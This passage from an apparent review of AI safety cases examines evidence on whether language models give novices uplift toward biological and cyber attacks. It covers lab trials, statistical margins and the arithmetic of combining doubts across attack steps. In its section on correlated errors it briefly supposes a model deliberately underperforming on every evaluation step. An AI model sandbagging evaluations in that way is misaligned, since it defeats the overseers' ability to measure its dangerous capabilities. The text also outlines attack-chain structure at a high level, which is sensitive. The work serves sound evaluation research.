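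For a step claim, the success rates matter more than the differences between them. With 50% again as the threshold, cell culture was not a missing step for these novices, because more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Cloning and virus production were missing steps, and the models did not supply them. The upper 95% limits on the success rates with models are about 25% for cloning and 28% for virus production. The virus production rate includes participants who could not attempt that step because they had not got through cell culture, but even among those with models who qualified, only about a quarter succeeded. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that in mid-2025 a typical novice working alone for eight weeks remained blocked at these two steps even with access to models.

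### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

In the original data on cloning, 60 participants with access to models requested materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This at first seemed to show that novices fail at the lab work even when they know what to do.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They report that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

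The true success rate for hands-on work may be lower than 41%, because participants who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also gives no matching figure for the internet-only group. But it changes the explanation of why participants failed, because choosing the pieces is purely a computer task, where a model should be most useful, and the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice. If all 60 participants had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or 32% instead of 16%.

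Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope much better with badly written prompts. They compared the models' advice, not people's results, so they can predict greater uplift but have not measured it. Still, a developer can no longer cite the 2025 trial as good evidence that a 2026 model doesn't supply the cloning step, because the novices failed partly because of a weakness that newer models have largely lost. In safety cases, this kind of objection is called an undercutting defeater.

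The internet-only results should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on any model. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that novices' baseline ability had been a major point of disagreement. He also says such evidence is hard to keep current. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies can repeat for every release. He notes that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model that anyone can download.

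### Planning, protocols and computer work

In a 2024 exercise by RAND, 15 teams wrote plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered participants, so the result is now only of historical interest.

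Anthropic removed the safeguards for its own planning trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one where groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In a more specialised trial, people with doctoral-level training were asked to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic reports in its system cards that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as an internet-only group, and participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high.

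If a single serious error makes a protocol useless, a group can nearly double its score with a model's help and still not produce one that works. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctoral-level training averaged 0.64 with models and 0.37 without, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The share of participants whose protocol contains no fatal error is therefore better evidence than the average score of whether a model can supply a step. The gap between 1.82 and 1.97 is also too small to show that the newer model helps more, unless the groups were large.

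The largest effects so far come from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, the novices with models beat experts who had no AI help.

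This study and Active Site's laboratory study used much the same generation of models, so newer models can't explain the difference between the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, although this study scored answers to set problems and Active Site's required a finished physical product. Developers should at least expect models to supply the steps done on a computer first, and should be slow to rely on those steps as barriers.

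Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A trial with novices therefore doesn't show the most a model could contribute. If the model can do a step by itself, an attacker may only have to learn not to interfere.

### What a null result can rule out

A result of "no significant difference" means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the other group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual rates were about 6%. With rates that low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

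A safety case should therefore cite the interval rather than the lack of statistical significance. For the core tasks, the interval is evidence against an increase of more than about 7 percentage points, but the baseline is so low that the interval still allows for a success rate 2.6 times as high. The limit in points matters more for whether a typical novice crosses a 50% threshold, and the ratio for how many novices in a large population would succeed. For cell culture, the interval doesn't exclude a gain of 28 percentage points.

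Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either a pre-release version of Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. The trial therefore can't establish that Beam adds nothing to what Kimi K3 provides. Even a much larger trial of this design would not measure how much either model adds to internet search.

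One improvement is to decide beforehand how much uplift would matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* sets such a threshold for an Amazon study of 527 non-experts. It counts uplift as "material" only if the difference is statistically significant and is at least 10% of the scoring range, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. By this rule, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

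An inability argument, though, needs the opposite burden of proof. A small or noisy study is less likely to meet the rule, so poor evidence makes a model look safer. The developer should instead assume that the uplift is at least as large as the chosen margin until the data show that it is smaller. Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most a set amount worse than an old one.

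The trial then succeeds only if the upper confidence limit on the uplift is below the margin δ. Let p₀ be the success rate without the model, p₁ the rate with it, and d the true difference, p₁ − p₀. For a 90% chance of success at one-sided 95% confidence, each group needs roughly

8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (δ − d)²

people. The formula is an approximation and works poorly when successes are very rare. If 15% of people succeed with or without the model, the numbers are:

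| Uplift to rule out | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 35 points | 18 |
| 20 points | 55 |
| 10 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 875 |

If the model truly adds 3 points, ruling out an uplift of 10 takes about 480 people per group instead of 220. Active Site's trial was large enough to rule out big effects, but not modest ones, on most tasks.

A margin of 35 points is the distance from a 15% baseline to a 50% threshold, so a trial of 36 people could show that the average novice stays below the threshold. But it could easily miss a capable minority. If the model enabled 5% of novices to do the step, a group of 18 would have a 40% chance of including none of them. When the population of possible attackers is large, the developer should choose a smaller margin or recruit the most promising people who fit the profile.

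The margin should also reflect how much the uplift would affect the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only a judgement, but it gives a developer some basis for choosing a margin.

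### Time, practice and motivation

Even a trial with narrow uncertainty intervals measures only how volunteers perform under the researchers' conditions. Active Site's participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. In the internet-only group, the median time to succeed at cell culture was 45 days, which left little of the eight-week trial for virus production. A determined attacker might continue for a year, so researchers should report whether the success rate is still rising when the trial ends, as with computing budgets.

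Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a picture might have helped the model diagnose a failing experiment. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped. Researchers could test whether more skilled use would help by adding a third group with much longer training.

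Motivation is harder to reproduce. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who did their written tasks an hourly wage, with no reward for good answers. An attacker might persist long after a paid participant had lost interest. The Amazon study gave each participant a fixed budget and a page-long profile of a fictional attacker, including a life history and motives. A profile may make a written plan more realistic, but it can't make someone keep repeating a failed experiment. Paying participants for success at each step would probably motivate them more.

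Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps into one process. The volunteers also didn't need to hide their work. It is unknown how far these differences offset one another, so a developer should list them separately and say which way each one biases the result.

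### Is hands-on skill a dependable barrier?

Developers who make a blocking-step claim in biology often have tacit knowledge in mind. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that such expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

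They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer organisms. Most of these people had teachers and proper facilities, so the numbers are weak evidence that a novice could learn alone, but better evidence that an attacker could recruit someone who already has the skills.

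The Active Site trial supports both sides. In the internet-only group, 55% of novices taught themselves cell culture, which was thought to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so beginners may be able to learn some manual skills even without AI. But most of those who attempted virus production failed. In cloning, 17 of the 29 participants who had the right pieces and method still failed, so correct advice was not enough for most of them.

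Brent and McKelvey go further than Jia and colleagues, arguing that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their examples concern the guidance that models give, and only a trial can show whether novices can carry it out. Automation could make that question less important, because an attacker with access to a liquid-handling robot would need less manual skill. In a test reported in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a small OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on such a robot.

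On this evidence, "hands-on skill" is too broad to serve as a blocking step. A developer would make a stronger case by naming a particular procedure and showing that people who match the profile still fail at it with current models and a realistic amount of time. For novices working alone, the harder bench procedures were still a barrier in mid-2025, though a less secure one than the first reading of the trial suggested. The novice results can't substitute for trials with expert teams, which Righetti expects to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

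## How doubts about separate steps and actors combine

However carefully a developer tests a model, there is still some probability that its claim about each step is false. A safety case has to combine these doubts into one about its main claim. Doubt is different from an attacker's chance of success. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares it to the doubt about a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine all day and be 95% confident, because 19 out of 20 such predictions have come true. Similarly, a developer may claim that a model cannot get novices through a step and put the doubt about that claim at 5%.

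### Two rules for claims that must all be true

The same paper tries out two rules for combining confidence. Both come from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. Suppose a claim C follows when a side-claim W and several narrower claims, S₁ to Sₙ, are all true. Confidence in C is then the probability that all of them are true together. If they are independent, so that learning about one is no guide to the others, this is the product

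P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The other rule adds up the doubts. C loses its support if at least one of the supporting claims is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ).

This rule's bound holds however the claims are related, and the sum of the doubts is exact when no two claims can be false together. The paper mistakenly treats the rule as also assuming independence and calls the sum exact when the claims are independent, though this does not affect its calculations. Suppose two claims have doubts of 0.10 and 0.20. If they cannot both be false, the total doubt is 0.30. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28. If the first can be false only when the second is, it is 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance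 2.0 Arguments*, correctly list the rule as needing "no dependency assumptions".

Those calculations concern one claim in the cyber template, that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and withdraw the model within one more. Each of these three steps is a claim with its own evidence and side-claim, and another side-claim supports dividing the main claim into three, which makes seven components. With illustrative values, such as 0.6 for the evidence on detection, the product rule gives an overall confidence of about 0.2 and the sum rule gives zero.

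For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% confidence (0.9927 by the product rule and 0.9929 by the sum rule). According to the paper, that level would probably be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment, and a full safety case would have many more components. With fifty equally doubtful components, each would need about 99.9%.

Both rules also lower the calculated confidence when a developer writes down a hidden assumption as a separate claim, even though this improves the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that deleting a whole branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either rule for general use. Their newer method starts with how the narrower claims support the broader one. In one example, three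 claims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. If all three must be true and nobody knows how they are related, the sum rule guarantees a confidence of only 0.55. If they are independent grounds for the same conclusion, the confidence is 0.997.

Doubts combine in two ways in a step-by-step inability argument. The strong step claim requires the developer to be right about every missing step, so doubts about the steps add up. Under the blocking-step claim, the developer is wrong about an actor only if the model supplies all of that actor's missing steps, but being wrong about even one actor makes the claim false.

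### The five-step example with numbers

In the five-step example, the novice lacks steps 3, 4 and 5, the trained individual lacks 4 and 5, and the small team lacks only 5. Suppose a developer tests a model and concludes that it supplies none of these steps, with doubts of 0.30 about step 3, 0.10 about step 4 and 0.05 about step 5. Assume for now that each doubt is the same for every actor and that the lists of steps and actors are correct.

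The doubt about the strong step claim is at most 0.45, the sum of the three separate doubts. If those doubts are independent, it is 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.40. It is at least 0.30, the doubt about step 3 alone.

The blocking-step claim does much better.

| Actor | Steps the model would have to supply | Doubt if independent | Highest possible doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.0015 | 0.05 |
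| Trained individual | 4 and 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Small team | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least one of the three | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The total is exactly 0.05 no matter how the doubts are related, because the actors' missing steps are nested. If step 5 blocks the team, it also blocks the novice and the trained individual, so including them adds no doubt.

Suppose we add a specialist who lacks only step 3. The blocking-step claim is now false if the model supplies either step 3 or step 5, so the doubt rises to 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.34, and could be as high as 0.35. That makes it almost as doubtful as the strong claim. The evidence about the model has not changed. The doubt rises because step 3, which has the weakest evidence, is the specialist's only barrier, while the novice faced two others as well.

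An author can apply the same reasoning to any number of actors and routes:

1. For each actor and route, list the missing steps. Cross out any list that contains the whole of another list.
2. For each remaining list, multiply the doubts about its steps if they are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, use the smallest of them.
3. Add the results. The sum is an upper bound on the total doubt.

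With the specialist included, the lists are {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5}, {5} and {3}. The first two can be dropped because they contain {5}. The remaining lists, {5} and {3}, give the bound of 0.35.

Multiplication usually gives the lowest figure an author can hope for in the second stage. The true figure could be lower if models that were good at one step tended to be bad at another, but a more capable model will more often be better at both.

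Alternative routes raise the total doubt as additional actors do. If the team could replace step 5 with another step that it also lacks, and the doubt about the replacement is 0.08, the doubt about the team rises to as much as 0.13. Many small doubts can also add up to a serious one. If twenty actors each depend on a different blocking step, and each step has a doubt of 0.01, the total may reach 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that ten minor concerns left over at the end of a review may be acceptable, but a hundred may not be.

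### Errors that affect every step at once

The doubt of 0.0015 for the novice depends on the three doubts being independent, which is unlikely. The same staff will often test all the steps, using the same agent software and computing limit. If they are bad at drawing out the model's abilities, they will probably underestimate it on every step, and a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on all of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds the same problem in its seven-day claim, where the people who detect attacks, revise the safety case and withdraw the model may share a budget, a team and research.

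Suppose there is a 3% chance that the testers under-elicited every step so badly that the model in fact supplies all three. If this error comes on top of the doubts already counted, the novice's doubt becomes

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.031,

about twenty times the original figure. If the three stated doubts already include the shared error, the result is still about 0.030. More barriers would hardly help. For a novice who lacked ten steps, each with a doubt of 0.10, multiplication would give one in ten billion, but the 3% chance of a shared error would keep the doubt at about 0.03.

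If the 0.05 for step 5 already includes the shared error, the doubt about the three nested actors stays at 0.05, because it was not calculated by multiplying. The doubt about the strong claim falls from 0.40 to 0.36, because the developer's mistakes now tend to happen together. An author who wrongly assumes the mistakes are independent will therefore be too confident that several barriers stop an actor, and somewhat too pessimistic about the strong claim.

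The possible error is largest when the evidence is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two grounds for a conclusion, each with 49% confidence. If the grounds are independent, the combined confidence is 74%, but depending on how they overlap it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

For arguments with complicated dependencies, they recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which judgements depend on which and attaches probabilities to them. In their invented example, software tests may use a faulty standard for what counts as a pass, and faulty software passes them 33% of the time. If the developers first make sure the specification is easy to test, the standard is more likely to be sound and the figure falls to 13%. A network for an inability argument could treat the quality of elicitation the same way, as one uncertain quantity that influences the results for every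 step.

The independence assumption is what Barrett and colleagues call a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that may be true enough for the decision at hand. They want authors to search for such simplifications and justify each one. Independence needs no justification for the three nested actors because the total doesn't depend on it, but in a claim about novices alone, assuming it would hide most of the doubt.

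### Doubts about the lists and the actors

The calculation so far assumes that the lists of routes, steps and actors are correct. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an overlooked route makes the blocking-step claim false and another 5% chance that an overlooked actor does. For the original three actors, the total doubt rises from 5% to as much as 15%, or about 14% if the three doubts are independent. Roughly two thirds of that doubt comes from the lists, and further tests of step 5 can't reduce that part.

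Bloomfield and Rushby show how a doubtful side-claim can cancel the benefit of having several barriers. Two independent grounds with confidences of 95% and 90% together give 99.5%. But if confidence in the side-claim that the grounds are diverse and sufficient is only 90%, the total falls to 89.5%, below the 95% that the better ground seemed to offer alone.

The main claim can still be true if the list omits a route, because something may also block the attacker on that route. If there is a 20% chance that the list omits a route and a 25% chance that the model would get someone through it, the omission adds 5 percentage points to the doubt. An author who can't estimate the second probability should add the full 20 points.

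To support a claim that a list of hazards is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that the developers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is reasonable in an industry with long experience of its hazards. For AI-assisted attacks, especially in biology, the same evidence would show that the developers had been careful but give much less reason to think they had found every route.

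Assurance 2.0 sorts the doubts that remain after review into doubts about the logic, the evidence, and whether a valid reasoning step suits the actual use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes adding "contextual doubt", which comes from conditions outside the developer's control. Its checklist includes attackers with undisclosed AI tools and kinds of attacker the author never considered.

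Mistakes about what an actor already has can also undo the nesting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trained individual can already do step 5. That individual would in effect be a new attacker who lacks only step 4, where the doubt is 0.10. If these possibilities are independent, the total doubt becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.069.

Doubts about a single step may also differ between actors, because some actors get more help from a model than others. If the doubt about step 3 is 0.30 for novices, it may be 0.40 for the specialist, who knows what to ask. Using the specialist's figure raises the total from 0.34 to 0.43. If more skilled actors always get at least as much help, the author can use the doubt for the most skilled actor for everyone who lacks the step.

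That shortcut fails if the model can sometimes get a novice, but not the team, through a step, for example because experts ignore its good advice. The novice's success would then no longer guarantee the team's, so the doubts about each actor would have to be added. This makes little difference in the example, where the total is at most 0.0015 + 0.005 + 0.05, or 0.0565, if the doubts about the steps are independent.

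### Are the numbers too subjective to use?

All these calculations start from someone's judgement. Nobody can observe how often a claim such as "this model does not supply step 5" turns out to be false, and two careful reviewers might assign it doubts of 0.02 and 0.15. Goemans and colleagues avoided setting a numerical risk threshold in the cyber template partly because of such problems.

The main critics of numerical confidence are two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined twelve proposed methods and, by altering the proposers' own examples, found that the methods could produce implausible results. In one case, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.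 They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that those methods are meant to check the logic and measure confidence at the same time. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and address defeaters, then calculate confidence. They would reject an argument before doing any arithmetic if they had almost no confidence in its list of hazards. Even if they did the calculation, multiplying by confidence in the list would reduce the result to 0.009%. This answers the example, but it does not show that the inputs are accurate.

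Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers on more modest grounds. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can sharpen people's thinking or suppress their judgement. In their 2024 paper, they write that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using the calculations to compare arguments and decide where to spend effort.

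A single number also hides why someone is unsure. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, these are usually r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2). With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With a hundred pieces on each side, belief and disbelief are each about 0.495 and uncertainty is about 0.01. Both cases would normally give a doubt of 0.5, but a few more tests would probably change it much only in the first case.

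The method also reduces uncertainty as independent evidence accumulates, but it averages dependent evidence to help avoid counting the same mistake several times. Someone still has to judge which evidence is independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for an argument that has already passed a logical review.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses language models in place of human experts in a variation of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting and revising experts' estimates. The aim is to make the inputs easier to reproduce, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may share blind spots.

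The objection is a convincing reason not to use a figure such as 0.05 to certify that a model is safe. It has less force against conclusions that don't depend on the exact inputs. A reviewer who believes none of the numbers can still accept that the claim about the three nested actors depends only on step 5, whatever the doubts about steps 3 and 4, and that adding the specialist makes step 3 critical.

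How much doubt is acceptable also depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if it is correct and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose that R₁ is 1 unit, R₂ is 100 and P is 0.95. The total is 5.95, and 84% of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. For a catastrophic harm, even a rough estimate of doubt may therefore matter more than a precise estimate of the risk when the argument holds.

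### Which evidence reduces doubt most

Which new evidence is most valuable depends on which claim the developer is defending and which actors are on the list. This table shows the total doubt after various improvements, assuming the doubts are independent and leaving out doubts about the lists.

| New evidence | Strong step claim | Blocking-step claim, original three actors | Blocking-step claim, with the specialist |
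|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Halves the doubt about step 3 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Halves the doubt about step 4 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Halves the doubt about step 5 | 0.39 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| Reveals a sixth necessary step that only the specialist lacks, with a doubt of 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

For the strong claim, the developer should start by improving the evidence about the most doubtful step. For the blocking-step claim, the first candidates are steps that are some actor's only barrier. Better evidence about step 4 doesn't help the blocking-step claim, because every actor who lacks step 4 also lacks step 5. If the list of actors includes the specialist, finding a second barrier for the specialist helps this claim more than halving the doubt about the first, provided the two don't share a cause of error. Finding one also makes the strong claim more doubtful,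 because it adds a step that the model must be unable to supply.

The kind of evidence matters as much as the step. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁, in supporting a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first alone, but likely if the claim were also true. Repeating the same test rarely meets this condition. Suppose the doubt about step 5 is 0.05, and a model that can't supply the step fails a further test 99% of the time. If the same team repeats its test, a model that can supply the step might still fail 95% of the time, because the team makes the same mistakes. Another failure would then reduce the doubt only to 0.048. If a second team with different methods would miss the ability only 20% of the time, a failure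 on its test would reduce the doubt to about 0.01.

An independent attempt at elicitation can also reduce the doubt about many steps at once. If the second team has a one-in-five chance of repeating the error that affected every step, and it fails to get more out of the model, the chance of that error falls from 3% to less than 1%. When an actor faces several barriers, this second attempt is more useful than extra runs of the original tests on any single step.

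Once new tests do little to reduce doubt, the largest part of the total may be doubt about whether the lists of routes and actors are complete. The developer could then ask outsiders to look for missing routes and actors, especially someone like the specialist who lacks only the least certain step. This search may well raise the calculated doubt, as it did in the example. If it does, the earlier figure was too low, and the developer has learned this before an attacker did.

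*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking defeaters by how likely they are to prove correct, how much they would damage the argument and how much work it would take to investigate them. A quick check that could well overturn the case should come before a long one that will probably change nothing. The ranking assumes that defeaters are independent, so the developer should move a defeater up the list if it threatens several steps at once.

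## From step success rates to the chance of a completed attack

The step claims do not cover help that leaves an actor's chance of completing a step below the stated level, even if the model more than doubles that chance, from 20% to 45%. To estimate how such partial help affects a whole attack, an analyst has to combine the attacker's success rates across the steps, rather than the chances that the developer's claims are wrong.

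### Chains and alternative routes

If an attack has n necessary steps, the chance of completing it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that the formula is then exact and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

It is easy to forget that each step's success rate should be measured among attackers who completed the earlier steps. People who are good at one step are often good at the next, so multiplying rates from separate tests will usually make an attack look harder than it is. Suppose half of a group of attackers can do all five steps of an attack and the other half can do none. Separate tests would show a 50% success rate for each step, and multiplying the five rates would give 3%. The true figure is 50%, because anyone who completes the first step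 will complete the rest.

If there are K independent routes and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K).

Two routes with chances of 30% and 40% together give 58%. Many weak routes can also add up to a serious threat, since ten routes with a 2% chance each give 18%. The formula overstates the danger if the same obstacle, such as an alert defender, would defeat several routes. It also doesn't apply if trying one route rules out the others, for example because a failed attempt exposes the attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has a separate rule for attackers who must choose one route. With the 30% and 40% routes, the best choice gives 40%.

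Routes that share a step are not independent. If two routes both begin with a step that succeeds half the time, and each continues with its own step that succeeds 60% of the time, each route has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²), or 42%, because both routes fail if the shared step fails. Treating the routes as independent would overstate that chance as 51%.

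### Why small gains multiply

In a chain of steps, the effect of a model's help depends on the factor by which it raises each step's success rate. For example, an attack might have four fairly easy steps, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a hard one with a rate of 0.05.

| Change | Chance of completing the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | |
| First step rises from 0.9 to 1 | 1.7% | 11% |
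| Hard step rises from 0.05 to 0.15 | 4.5% | 3 times |
| All four easier steps rise to 1 | 5.0% | 3.3 times |

Tripling the success rate of the hard step triples the chance of a completed attack, while raising a step from 90% to 100% raises that chance by only 11%. But raising all four easier steps to 100% increases the chance more than tripling the hard step's rate does.

A developer who sets a separate limit for each step can therefore miss a large increase in the chance of a completed attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a success rate of 0.40, and a model raises every rate to 0.52. Each rate rises by a factor of 1.3, which would satisfy a rule that no step's rate may rise by more than a factor of 1.5. But the chance of completing the attack rises from 1.0% to 3.8%, a factor of 3.7.

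A fixed threshold has the same weakness. If the five rates rise from 0.38 to 0.49, none reaches 50%, so the model supplies no step and both step claims are true. But the attacker's overall chance of success is now about 3.6 times what it was.

Developers therefore need a limit on the overall gain as well as limits on single steps. If they decide that a model may at most double the chance of a completed attack, the factors by which it raises the success rates of the separate steps must not multiply to more than 2. If all steps gain equally, each of five steps may gain about 15%, or each of ten steps about 7%. If one step gains 50%, the others together may gain a third.

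Gains this small are hard to measure in trials with people. A 15% gain on a step with a success rate of 0.40 is an increase of 6 percentage points. To rule that out, a developer would need about 1,150 people per group for that step alone, by the approximate sample-size formula for such trials. Testing several linked steps together would often be more practical.

A blocking step limits the chance of completing a route, because nobody can complete the route more often than its hardest step. But if the developer calls a step blocked whenever its success rate is below 50%, the claim guarantees only that the chance of completing each route is below 50%. To guarantee a chance below 1%, the developer has to show that on each route, either one step or several steps together succeed less than 1% of the time.

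### Help that saves time

Success rates also depend on how long attackers persist. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include this in a simple model of uplift. They estimate the expected harm from attacks as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The uplift is the value of R with the AI model minus its value without the model. (The paper's formula for the case without AI prints the curve for the case with AI, evidently by mistake.)

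In this invented example, most attackers give up early.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Average over all attackers | | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The model doubles the most persistent attackers' chance of success but more than triples the average chance, because it lets less persistent attackers succeed before they give up. A trial that recruited only very determined people would miss most of this effect.

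Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that the number of attempts stays fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think developers can make all of them conservative. A fixed number of attempts would not be conservative if an easier attack attracted more attackers, so the developer would have to choose a number high enough to include their attempts.

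### Estimates for nine cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to quantify a chain of steps comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, who published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and its application to cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in December 2025. Their method has six stages. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, and select tests that indicate what an AI model can do. Experts then estimate how a model with a given test result would change each factor, and a simulation combines the estimates.

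The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware attacks (encrypting a victim's data and demanding payment) on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, the researchers multiplied the chance of success by the number of attempts per year and the damage per successful attack.

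Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they judged how likely the attacker was to complete a step if a given test task was the hardest the AI could do. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their figures.

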